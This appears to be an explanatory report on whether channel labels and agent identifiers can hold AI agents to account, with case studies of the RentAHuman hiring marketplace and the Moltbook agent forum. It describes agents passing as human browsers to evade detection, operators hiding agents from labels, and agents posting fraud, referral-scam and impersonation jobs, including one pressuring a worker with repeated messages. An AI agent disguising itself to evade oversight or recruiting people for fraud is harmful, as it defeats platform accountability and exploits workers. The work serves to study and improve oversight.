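# Labels that show how an action was taken: can they hold AI agents to account on online platforms?

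## What a channel label records and who vouches for it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on an online platform, such as posting, editing or buying, with little or no human approval of each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can be asked to answer for it. Agents reach platforms through the same technical routes, or channels, as people and older software: a web page, an official app, or an API (application programming interface), which lets programs send requests without going through a screen. Many platforms log the channel, and some also show it to other users, for instance in a line under a post naming the app that sent it. A channel label is a visible or retrievable record of the channel used for an action. Whether such labels can hold agents to account depends first on what they record.

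When a comment on a recipe is posted through the web page, the browser sends a cookie that ties the request to a logged-in account, along with an IP address and a user-agent string, a line of text in which the browser identifies itself. A site can collect much more. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a test site that also stored the timing of each request, the settings that the visitor's software offered when it opened an encrypted connection, and the visitor's clicks, typing, scrolling and mouse movements.

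The platform's official app would send the same comment with a credential issued to the platform's own software, so the server can log "official app" and usually a version number. A request made with an API key, a secret string that the platform gives to an account holder, carries much less information. The server gets the key, the text, an IP address and a time, but no mouse movements, because there is no page. A registered app also involves a developer, who has told the platform about the software in advance and whose users then allow it to post for them. On Mastodon, an open-source social network, the record of a registered app holds a name, an optional website, and the ID and secret the app uses to get permission to act. Mastodon's documentation links that record to an "application" attribute on posts.

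The channel label is a platform's summary of all this in a word or two, and people easily read too much into it. It doesn't identify the author, since two people who share a login produce the same label. It also isn't evidence of who wrote the words. A chatbot's paragraph pasted into a web form is labelled "web", while sentences a novelist wrote and scheduled herself are labelled with the name of the scheduling app. Nor does the label show intentions, since an earthquake-alert service and a spammer can both hold API keys.

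Crossing the two kinds of actor with two common channels gives four cases:

| Who acts | Through the web page | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Types the comment; the log shows a web session | Runs a short script, or approves each request that an AI tool makes; the log shows an API key |
| An agent | Operates an ordinary browser; the log shows a web session | Sends the comment with a key; the log shows an API key |

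A channel label records how an action was submitted, but most readers want to know whether a person or a bot took it. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) faced this problem in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* when they tried to count automated posts on a job marketplace. A person could have used an API key directly, and a bot driving a browser would have looked like a web user, so they treated their figure for programmatic posts as a lower bound.

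The difficult case is an agent that acts through the web page. Browser automation, in which software operates an ordinary page as a person would, no longer requires specialist skill. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven commercial and open-source agents on three tasks on a test website, one of which was to open a forum thread, read it and write a long reply. All seven completed every task, typically within three minutes. Many such agents use the same browser engine as Chrome, so their user-agent strings look like those of ordinary users, and some run on the user's own computer behind a home internet connection.

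A server can often infer from its other data whether an agent took an action. That inference has an error rate, whereas a channel label follows directly from the credential. In the same study, a classifier told all seven agents apart from 56 student volunteers and from each other, mostly by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Some pasted their text in one go, or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse. The bot detection sold by Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for websites, caught one of the seven. Kang and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on six agents, but after three requests their classifier's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was a little over 60%. Both teams tested agents on sites they had built themselves, and the agents had no reason to imitate people. Wang and colleagues warn that later agents may behave more like humans.

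### Who could falsify the label

A self-declared label is one whose content the account or its operator chooses, such as a profile line reading "I am a bot". The account holder can easily falsify it to present a bot as a human or a human as a bot. User-agent strings are also self-declared, since any program can send any string. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found six that explicitly use Chrome-like strings from home or local addresses, and only seven whose developers publish stable strings and address ranges that a website could check. For 21 of the 30, it found no documentation that they disclose by default that they are AI.

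The server sets a platform-assigned label from the credential, and the client cannot change it. RentAHuman, the marketplace that Mehta and Deshkumar studied, has both kinds of label: an account prefix that the server sets, and a separate "agent type" field that proved unreliable. Only the platform itself or someone who steals another user's credential can falsify a platform-assigned label. It is easier for an agent to choose a different channel, such as the web page, where it is accurately labeled "web".

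Real labels can mix the two. On Mastodon, the credential links a post to an app, but the app's developer supplies the name, so a reader can trust that some registered app sent the post and still be wrong about what the app is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) classifies a registered app's client ID as a local identifier rather than a global one, because it has meaning only in the domain of the service that issued it. A platform therefore cannot recognise an agent from the ID that a different platform gave it.

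Signed labels avoid that problem. The agent's developer keeps a private cryptographic key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the private key, and any website can check the signature against the public key without asking or trusting the platform. A forger would need the private key. ChatGPT Agent, from OpenAI, was the only system in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that signed its requests this way. A valid signature shows only that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, not which customer typed the instruction. While so few agents sign their requests, a missing signature is weak evidence of anything.

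### The proposal for agent identifiers

Most channel labels predate AI agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a label designed for them, called an agent identifier. It is attached to some of an agent's outputs to show whether an AI agent is involved and, if wanted, which one. On an API request, it could be as simple as an extra header. The paper leaves the designer to decide which outputs carry the identifier (perhaps a purchase, but hardly every click), who can see it, and how specific it is. It can range from showing only that some agent acted to identifying a single running copy.

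An identifier can also lead to an "agent card" with information about the underlying system, the particular instance and its permissions, and the people and companies behind it. In the paper's example of a financial scam, a regulator gets complaints about an agent, matches the identifier in the transactions to the agent's card, and asks the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down. An ordinary channel label would have shown the regulator only that the transactions were made through an API.

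Later work has mostly favoured more specific identification. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes IDs for individual instances, down to a single chat session, with information available to whoever deals with them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) formalises the difference between an identifier, which no two agents in a domain may share, and a partial identifier, which several may. A fingerprint of a model's weights is a partial identifier, since two agents built from the same release have the same one. Most channel labels are also partial identifiers, each shared by many agents.

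Chan and colleagues suggest that the services agents need could require them to carry identifiers. A bank, for example, could refuse any agent without an identifier from a company it trusts. They acknowledge that an agent can avoid this check by skipping the API and using the service as a person would. In response, they suggest better detection, or proof of human identity for risky actions, and they hope that many developers will stay with APIs because APIs are more convenient. That hope was reasonable in 2024 but is weaker now that off-the-shelf agents can fill in forms and write forum replies in a browser, though an API is still the simpler route for an operator with nothing to hide. People can also run downloadable models on their own machines, with no company in the middle to attach an identifier.

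### What accountability needs besides a label

Chan and colleagues say that visibility is not sufficient by itself, and the political theory of accountability explains what is missing. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency alone does not meet this definition because nobody in particular has to look. Bovens also requires that a sanction be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

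Holding someone to account for an agent's comment requires an operator people can reach, a rule the comment could break, and a penalty that would matter to the operator. Wikipedia's bot flag is useful largely because it comes with an approval process and a named operator, while a "via API" label alone comes with none of this.

Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2011) argue in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability* that accountability does not always require the operator to be identifiable. In their working definition, an entity is accountable if, whenever it breaks a policy, there is some non-zero probability that it is, or could be, punished. Punishment means ending up worse off than if it had complied. They give the example of a second-price auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Bidding something other than one's true value can only hurt the bidder, so the penalty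 applies even if nobody learns who misstated a value, or that anyone did.

Platforms do something similar whenever they revoke an API key without knowing who holds it. By the same definition, revocation is a punishment only if the key was worth something. An operator who can get a new one free in a minute is hardly worse off. So a reachable operator matters most where accounts are cheap or where the harm is far larger than the account's value. An operator can be reachable without being publicly named. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to an authenticated person or company, and compares it to a car's licence plate. An intermediary can keep the operator's name private until someone with authority asks for it.

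Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, set the bar much higher. They have in mind harms that no single party designed, as when several add-on tools each pass a safety review and then break a regulation in combination. To assign responsibility for that, they argue, one needs a record of the agent's whole run that is quantifiable (it measures each party's contribution), traceable (it rests on verified execution records) and "interventionable" (it arrives early enough for someone to stop the agent). They define a party's causal contribution as

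κ = Pr(harm | what happened) − Pr(harm | what happened without that party's decisions).

Responsibility is then proportional to κ, and a party bears it only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any share that no individual party bears falls to the institutions that could have closed the gap. A channel label covers only the last step of such a run, where the action reaches the platform.

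Nobody observes κ directly, since it depends on a run that never took place. In the paper's preliminary experiments, monitors could identify runs heading for failure from their early steps much better than chance. This can help someone stop an agent, but it doesn't show whose fault the failure was. In the worked case, the authors themselves link a warning sign to a party, for example a badly aimed search query to the developer of a tool. They also address the objection that this record-keeping is expensive and favours large firms, answering that lack of trust, rather than cost, is holding agents back. That may be true, but small developers would still have to pay for the record-keeping.

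Their strongest claim is that responsible agents require explicit provenance. This is persuasive when a harm arises from components made by five companies. It looks too strong for an agent that spams a recipe site, because the site can revoke a key that took money or effort to get, and Feigenbaum and colleagues would already call that accountability.

### When hiding pays

A penalty works on an operator only if avoiding the label is a bad bet. Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. The reasoning carries over to an operator deciding whether to keep an agent out of the labelled channel. Let L be what the label would cost the operator, in lost reach or lost trust, say. Let c be the cost of hiding, p the chance that the platform catches the operator, and S the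 loss if it does. A risk-neutral operator hides when

L > c + pS.

In an illustrative case with L = 50, c = 5 and S = 200, a 10% chance of being caught makes the expected cost of hiding 5 + 20 = 25. That is less than 50, so hiding is worthwhile. At 30%, the expected cost rises to 5 + 60 = 65, and hiding is no longer worthwhile. The break-even point is a 22.5% chance of being caught.

If the operator stands to lose only a throwaway account worth 20, hiding costs just 25 even when detection is certain, so the operator hides every time. Better detection won't change that unless the operator has more to lose. When the operator does, a platform can raise either the probability of detection, p, or the size of the loss, S, and doubling either has the same effect on a risk-neutral operator. Becker shows that offenders who like risk respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity.

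The platform can also reduce L. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests looser rate limits on channels meant for agents, so that operators would have a reason to use them. If the label brings a net benefit, L is negative and nobody gains by avoiding the label. People then have a reason to claim it falsely, and how easily they can do so depends on whether the label is self-declared, platform-assigned or signed.

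### What a missing label is worth

Readers also draw conclusions when an account has no label. How reliable those conclusions are depends on coverage, the share of all automated actions that are labelled as automated. Suppose 200 of 1,000 accounts are automated, every account posts equally often, and no person carries the label. Without labels, a random account has a 20% chance of being automated. At 70% coverage, 140 of the automated accounts have labels and 60 don't, so 60 of the 860 unlabelled accounts are automated, or about 7%. At 95% coverage, the figure is 10 of 810, or about 1.2%.

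That result assumes all accounts post equally often, which is generous because software can post around the clock. If the 60 hidden accounts in the first case each post ten times as often as a person, they produce 600 of every 1,400 unlabelled posts, or 43%. The definition counts coverage by actions, so coverage in that case is also well below 70% unless the labelled accounts post as often as the hidden ones.

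The last ten accounts are also not a random sample. By the inequality above, they belong disproportionately to operators with the most to lose from a label or the least to fear from being caught, and those include the operators a platform most wants to find. High coverage also helps these operators slightly, because a reader who has learned that 99% of unlabelled accounts are people will trust a disguised agent more than a reader who expects one in five to be a bot. L therefore rises for operators who are still hiding their agents, and p or S has to rise with it to keep hiding unprofitable.

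## RentAHuman: one marketplace with a reliable label and an unreliable one

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people for jobs in the physical world, such as collecting a package, photographing a shopfront or attending a meeting. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes a typical hire. The agent searches a directory of people by skill, location and hourly rate, then either messages one of them or posts a job, which the site calls a "bounty". People apply, the agent picks one, and the site holds the payment in escrow until the worker sends proof of the work, usually a photo. By March, nearly 600,000 people had signed up to work.

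The site accepts job posts through an MCP server, a REST API and a website built for people. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard way for AI models to call outside tools and services, so an assistant with the right add-on can post a job much as it would run a web search. Any program with a key can call the REST API. In February 2026, each job post carried an ID for its poster, which began with `agent_` for posts made through MCP, `apikey_` for the REST API and `user_` for the website. That prefix is a channel label, although the site didn't present it to workers as one.

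Mehta and Deshkumar used these prefixes to count automated posts. On 20 February 2026 they downloaded the 303 job posts that the site's public API returned. Of these, 47 came through MCP from ten IDs, 52 through the REST API from 18 keys, and 204 through the web. The site's homepage advertised 12,049 bounties that day, which matches the total number of places in the 303 posts, since one post can ask for hundreds of workers.

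### Two labels on the same post

Mehta and Deshkumar judge that the server sets the prefix and the poster can't choose it. They infer this from how posters log in and don't report trying to forge a prefix. An MCP client connects through its own handshake, an API request needs a key issued by the site, and a web user logs in through a browser. The server has to identify the login method before it accepts a post, so it can set the prefix from the credential.

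Two other documents are consistent with this account. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a July 2026 profile of the site's API, lists separate login schemes for API keys and MCP identities. Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces the instructions for the site's own MCP software, which creates a public and private key pair on installation and derives the poster's ID from the public key. Posting under that ID requires the private key, but anyone can create a new identity with a single command.

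The same 303 posts also had a field called `agentType`, which was supposed to describe the poster. Its value was "human" on 300 of them, "other" on two and "founder" on one. According to Mehta and Deshkumar, it was "human" on every MCP post and every API post. The field is weak because, under the MCP software's instructions, the caller fills it in, and the sample value given there is "clawdbot".

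Mehta and Deshkumar describe "human" as the default for posts from the two programmatic channels, so the false labels on those 99 posts may not have been deliberate. An operator who never thought about the field would have ended up with a false label. A default of "unknown" would have been true, though just as uninformative.

Display names were no better. One MCP account put up 20 posts under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". Mehta and Deshkumar think this may have been a deliberate attempt to make the posts harder to link. A developer could also have been testing settings, since "User" looks like a default name. Either way, the posts would have looked to a worker as if they came from three employers, even though they all had the same account ID.

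The ID's prefix therefore showed the route, and the rest of it tied together posts that otherwise looked unrelated, but the ID didn't lead to an operator. In the version of the MCP software that Pkg Stats reproduces, an agent can register with just a name and an email address and immediately get an ID and an API key. Linking the account to a human operator with a short pairing code is optional. An operator whose new account is banned therefore loses almost nothing.

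### How many of the posts were automated?

The two programmatic channels together account for 32.7% of the posts. Mehta and Deshkumar treat this as a lower bound on the share posted by agents, because agents can also post through the website. The bound holds only if the 99 programmatic posts were automated. A person may have been behind some of them, so Mehta and Deshkumar looked for signs of automation.

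Programmatic posts came closer together than web posts. The median gap between consecutive posts in the same group was four minutes for programmatic posts and about 34 minutes for web posts. Of the programmatic gaps, 41.8% were shorter than 60 seconds, compared with 16.7% of the web gaps. There were twice as many web posts in the same fortnight, so the web posts would have been closer together if both groups had posted at random times. Part of the difference may come from the launch, since programmatic accounts were unusually active in the first three days.

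Single accounts give better evidence. The median gap between posts was 28 seconds for the account with three names, which had 20 posts, and 43 seconds for an API account with nine posts. Nobody writes a job description, a price and a list of requirements every 28 seconds, but a person could have prepared the jobs in advance and told an assistant to post them all.

The second check was for reused templates. The authors grouped titles that a standard text-matching tool scored as more than 70% similar, and found 55 clusters of near-duplicates. Some came from single programmatic accounts that repeatedly posted the same kind of software task or phone call. This is the weakest of the three checks, because the clusters were drawn from all posts, including web posts, and people also copy and paste.

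The third check concerned callback addresses, web addresses to which workers should send their results so that a program can collect them. Outside links of any kind appeared in 13 programmatic posts (13%) and 20 web posts (10%), so the presence of a link hardly separates the two groups. The destinations are more telling, because some posts gave 127.0.0.1 as the address for submitting results. That address always refers to the computer that opens it, so workers would have reached only their own machines. Most likely a program inserted its own test address and no person read the post before it went out.

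Together, the checks provide strong evidence for the five busiest programmatic accounts. These accounts produced 49 of the 99 posts, and each showed at least two of the three signs. For the other 50 posts, there is little evidence beyond the group's overall timing.

A job can also be posted automatically without the agent having decided for itself whom to hire. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, offered himself for work on the site. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. According to Becher, Rogers came to think that human founders were micromanaging the supposedly autonomous bots. If Adi was connected by MCP, the prefix `agent_` would have been correct whether or not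 a founder was dictating the messages.

### Did the channel predict abuse?

Two coders independently read all 303 posts and marked those that looked like a security problem. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), and they left out any post on which they couldn't settle a disagreement. They then sorted the marked posts into six classes.

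| Class | Posts | Example | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and credential fraud | 8 | Open email and phone-service accounts for the poster | Both web and programmatic |
| Identity proxy | 4 | Attend job interviews as someone else | Both web and programmatic |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Phone a public library to check its opening hours | At least 9 programmatic |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account for $1 | 3 by MCP |
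| Help with one-time passcodes | 1 | Unspecified "assistance" for $60 | Not given |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through the poster's link | All 5 programmatic |

On these figures, at least 17 of the 99 programmatic posts (17%) were abusive, compared with at most 18 of the 204 web posts (9%). So the channel was somewhat informative about abuse. But seven of the 17 came from one system, GroundAssist, which paid people to phone an institution and report back to a callback address. Without GroundAssist, the programmatic figure drops to at least 10 of 92 (11%), not far above the web's upper limit of 9%.

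The posts the coders counted also vary in severity. In one of the twelve reconnaissance posts, an MCP agent called "Clawdia" asked for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. The paper raises the fair concern that an agent that can arrange this can arrange something worse, but a request like this shouldn't count the same as identity fraud in a record of harm.

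Some of the most obvious fraud came from posts made on the web. One offered 15 people $15 each to create a new email account and use it to register with a phone service, a known way to stockpile verified accounts for spam. It drew 87 applications. Another offered $60 an hour, for an estimated 30 hours, to impersonate the owner of a professional profile in job interviews and then in daily work messages. Both posts had an accurate `user_` prefix, but it was useless for detecting the fraud.

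A channel label might do more against a scheme that no single post reveals. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian attorney who signed up as a worker, describes a hypothetical agent that wants to learn someone's daily routine. It pays one stranger to note when a person leaves a building, another to photograph a second address, and a third to record which car is parked at yet another address. If all three harmless-looking posts carried the same poster ID, the site could link them. An operator who expected this would use three identities, which takes three commands on RentAHuman.

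### The channel against seven content rules

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested a defence that ignores the channel and looks at what the post asks for. They wrote seven simple rules that looked for requests to create accounts, shared passwords, payment or contact outside the site, one-time passcodes, requests for secrecy or impersonation, large numbers of places at low prices, and paid social media follows. Together the rules flagged 52 posts. Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 of these as true cases and one as a false positive.

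If the site had instead held every programmatic post for review, the class counts imply that it would have checked 99 posts, found at least 17 abusive ones and missed up to 18 others. The rules look far better, but the test overstates their accuracy. The authors wrote them after labelling the posts and then tested them on those same posts. They argue that this order prevents circularity. It does mostly keep the rules from influencing the labels, but the authors could still fit the rules to labels they had already seen. Two borderline posts also became confirmed cases after the rules had caught them, and the authors didn't count obvious spam and test posts as false positives. The rules would surely do worse on new posts, especially once posters learned to reword their requests, as the authors acknowledge.

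Even if we give the evidence much less weight, reading the post seems a better way to find fraud than checking which channel it came through. The channel is more useful for deciding what to do next. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that sites limit how many jobs each key can post per hour and require a person's approval before an agent posts a risky one.

Some of the study's figures don't reconcile. The six classes add up to 35 posts, or fewer after adjusting for the two posts that the coders put in two classes, but the rules reportedly found 51 true cases. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which affects the comparison between channels. If the 16 missing cases all came through the web, the web's rate of abuse would rise to 34 in 204, or 17%, and the programmatic channels would no longer appear to have a higher rate. If they were all programmatic, the gap would be much larger.

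The paper is also inconsistent about the `agentType` field. It describes an account called "OmegaAI Bot" as having the type "other" and elsewhere lists it as an API account, which can't be true if every API post had the type "human". Only three posts in the whole set had a type other than "human", so the general finding still holds.

The sample is also a single snapshot of a new site. More than half of the posts date from launch week, and the programmatic share fell to 24.3% afterwards, so 32.7% was probably not a stable figure. Many early users weren't hiring anyone. Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* quotes a Swiss architect who used a bounty to advertise his own services and a user who posted one to complain about the site's page navigation. Posts like these inflate the web total, so the programmatic share of real job offers was higher than the data suggest. The public API also left out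 hidden and deleted posts, so the data exclude anything that moderators, if there were any, had already removed.

### Showing workers the channel

Mehta and Deshkumar propose that RentAHuman tell workers whether each job came through MCP, the API or the web, and that it require an accurate `agentType`. Workers may be unknowingly helping with a fraud, and in February they had no reliable way to tell whether software had hired them. The change would take little work, since the server already had the information.

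Nobody has tested how workers would react to seeing which channel a job was posted through. When they couldn't see it, they applied at similar rates, with 5.5 applications per hundred views for web posts and 4.8 for programmatic ones. These rates need some caution because the study gives two different totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953. If workers avoided jobs marked "API", operators would have a reason to send their agents through the website. Workers might also read "web" as "a real person, so probably safe", which would have helped whoever posted the interview job. "Posted through the website" would be safer wording than "human".

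The "MCP" label also doesn't show who owes the money, which is what matters most to an unpaid worker. As JURIST points out, an agent has no legal identity, so the other party to the contract has to be the developer, the company that owns the account or the site itself.

Mehta and Deshkumar also propose a rule that would help workers more directly. The site would stop posters from closing a job after people have applied unless they pay or formally reject the applicants. One of the authors had applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 jobs marked "completed" in the data, 35 had no worker assigned. Mehta and Deshkumar take this as a sign of systematic exploitation, though some of those posters may have given up and closed the job.

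In February, none of the 303 posts had named an agent or bot in the type field, but by late spring some did. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 778 RentAHuman job listings from 31 May 2026 and found 71 labelled as coming from an agent or bot, 676 labelled human and 31 labelled "other". The new labels were still hard to trust. YeckehZaare describes them as "self-reported or platform-assigned", so a reader can't tell who vouches for any given one. The 71 listings appeared under only 19 display names. One name appeared on 36 of them and on 13 listings labelled human, although two posters can share a name.

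YeckehZaare was mainly interested in the proof of work that listings require, such as identity documents, location or repeated check-ins. There was no clear difference between the two labels on a scale of these demands from 0 to 5: 58.3% of agent-labelled listings scored 4 or 5, against 55.9% of human-labelled ones. Agent-labelled listings more often required physical action (75.0% against 44.7%), and many of them were for research fieldwork. YeckehZaare treats this pattern as a hypothesis because the comparison was exploratory and involved so few names. If it holds, workers can get a hint from the label about the kind of job on offer, but can tell little about how intrusive it will be.

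The site shows little sign of having adopted the proposal to show the channel. Neither the instructions for the MCP software nor RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, mentions such a label. The homepage advises people who are hiring to check a worker's profile verification but offers workers no matching check on whoever is hiring them. The site does use server-set information internally to control permissions. According to Pkg Stats, only accounts that the server has given a special operator status can create long-running data-collection jobs, and the MCP tools can't create them at all.

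## Moltbook: people posting under an agent label

On RentAHuman, posts made by software carried the label "human". Moltbook had the opposite problem, because people could post there as agents. Matt Schlicht opened the site, a forum laid out much like Reddit, in late January 2026. Only AI agents were supposed to post, and people could read. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. Within days the agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete, and screenshots of their posts spread worldwide.

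Moltbook was for agents only, so every post in effect carried an agent label. The evidence for that label was that posts arrived through an API.

On 30 January, the developer Simon Willison described how an agent joins Moltbook. Its owner sends it a link to an instruction file on Moltbook's website, with commands for registering, reading and posting. According to a copy of the file on ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for agents, the agent submits a name and a description and gets back an API key, a claim link and a short code. It passes the claim link to its owner, who posts the code on X (formerly Twitter) to claim the agent. A later copy, hosted by LM Studio, adds an email check before the owner posts the code. Posts to Moltbook are then sent with the API key.

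The post on X links an X account to the agent, and the key shows that the sender of a post had the key, but neither shows who wrote the text. A person can send the same requests as an agent, or leave the agent running and dictate its posts. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* describes how a security researcher joined the site disguised as a bot and found mostly spam and scams.

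People also had a reason to pose as agents on Moltbook. An agent label often makes people trust an account less, but there it attracted an audience, because a post about machine consciousness was news only if a machine had written it. Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who tested the site's security, suggested in The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* that some people were playing on fears of a robot takeover.

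### Exposed keys and staged posts

For a time, an API key didn't even show that a post came from the agent's owner. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security company's researchers found a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database limits what its holder can do, but Moltbook had set no limits. The researchers could read the API keys of about 1.5 million agents and could have posted as any of them. After a first fix, they could still edit other accounts' posts, and they changed one to prove it. Moltbook fixed the last flaw on 1 February, about three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

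*Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, in The Next Web, reports that researchers traced a dramatic viral post to someone who had used the security hole to post under an agent's credentials. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes a separate check by Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Stewart found that several widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site.

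Wiz also found that the 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, or 88 agents each on average, and that nothing stopped anyone from registering more. Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". But this finding is about who owned the agents, and someone who owns 88 agents may not have written any of their posts.

An account called eudaemon_0 shows how hard it can be to separate a person's influence from an agent's own behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* points out that the account favoured a messaging app made by its own human user, and suggests that the agent was excessively loyal, perhaps with the user directly controlling some of its posts. Yet the posting was almost certainly automated. *Autoreflection* (2026) counts 310 posts and 6,224 comments from the account in eleven days, with 48% of the gaps between comments shorter than five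 seconds.

### Telling people from agents by their timing

Ning Li, of Tsinghua University, tried to detect human involvement from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents have a "heartbeat", a schedule on which they wake up and run through a list of tasks, and Moltbook originally had them check the site every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while a person who steps in to prompt a post would do so at odd times. The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an account's posts:

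CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap.

Suppose two accounts each make five posts over 16 hours. The first account's posts are 3, 5, 3 and 5 hours apart. The mean gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 1 hour, so the coefficient of variation (CoV) is 0.25. The second account's posts are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours apart. The mean is still 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 5.2 hours, so the CoV is 1.3. Li would class the first account as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

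The version of the paper dated 12 February 2026 covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts over fourteen days. Li calculated the CoV only for the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. The calculation excludes comments because agents can reply to others at any time.

| CoV | Accounts | Share | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
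| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

Li could not classify 82% of the accounts in the data because they posted too rarely. Of the rest, 15.3% look autonomous and 54.8% look human-influenced. The 5,387 accounts that look human-influenced are less than 10% of all the accounts.

The bigger problem is that an agent can follow its heartbeat and still post irregularly, because it decides at each check whether to post. If it posts at random with probability q per check, the CoV of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − q). An agent that posts at a quarter of its checks would have a CoV of about 0.87, and it would have to post at more than three-quarters of them to get below 0.5.

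The schedule also changed partway through Li's data. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that on 5 February the site shortened the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted at every check for one day on the old schedule and one day on the new would have a CoV of about 1.24, so Li would count it as human-influenced even if no human had intervened.

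Zerhoudi and colleagues also examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running in early March. They rated 99 irregular, with a CoV of at least 0.7, but most were plainly software, with median gaps of under four minutes between actions. One account took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These figures include comments, so they aren't directly comparable with Li's, but they show that software often works in bursts. Mehta and Deshkumar treated rapid posting on RentAHuman as a sign of automation, while Li treats uneven posting as a sign of a person, so a burst followed by a long silence fits both descriptions.

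The method can also mistake a person for an autonomous agent. Someone who posts every morning at breakfast has a CoV near zero. Li acknowledges that an operator could prompt an agent at regular intervals to imitate a heartbeat.

### How well does the outage support the method?

Li had no posts of known authorship to test the method on. Promotional wording and the kind of X account behind an agent had almost no relation to its timing class. Li takes this to mean that the three signals capture different aspects of human involvement, but we would also expect this result if timing were a poor guide to human involvement.

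The main support comes from an outage of about 44 hours after the security breach, when Moltbook reset every agent's key. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart on 3 February, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated accounts came back first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the outage to 47.9% on 3–6 February, and attributes this to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before their operators did. These explanations contradict each other. If every agent needed a new key, an agent's early return mainly shows that its owner was paying attention.

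The dates are also inconsistent. In the methods section, Li dates the start of the outage to 17:35 UTC on 31 January, which would make it 68 hours long. But 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, recorded posts on the site more than three hours after that start time.

### Who started the viral stories?

Li traced six viral topics to the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords, then compared how common each topic was before and after the outage. Li counted a topic as human-seeded if the first account had a CoV above 1 or if the topic was less than half as common after the outage, unless it matched Moltbook's own suggestions.

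| Topic | Timing of the first account | Drop after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| "Crustafarianism", a crustacean-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear (CoV 0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
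| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account, but this is weak evidence. Li could classify only four of the first accounts, and only 15.3% of classified accounts are autonomous, so four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

The drop after the outage is weak evidence too. Use of the phrase "my human" fell more than most of the topics that Li attributes to people, even though Moltbook's instructions had encouraged agents to use it. A fad can also fade even if nobody staged it. Li's conclusion that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven" therefore seems too strong, although people did stage some of the famous posts and nobody has shown that agents came up with the rest unprompted.

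Li's evidence of coordination is much better. Four accounts posted 131,399 comments, almost all on 5 February. These made up 32.4% of the comments collected in the initial period. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. One operator probably ran all four, although the comments were more varied than Li expected from a single source. "Agent" was a fair label for each account, but readers who took them for four independent agents were probably wrong.

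### A puzzle to keep people out

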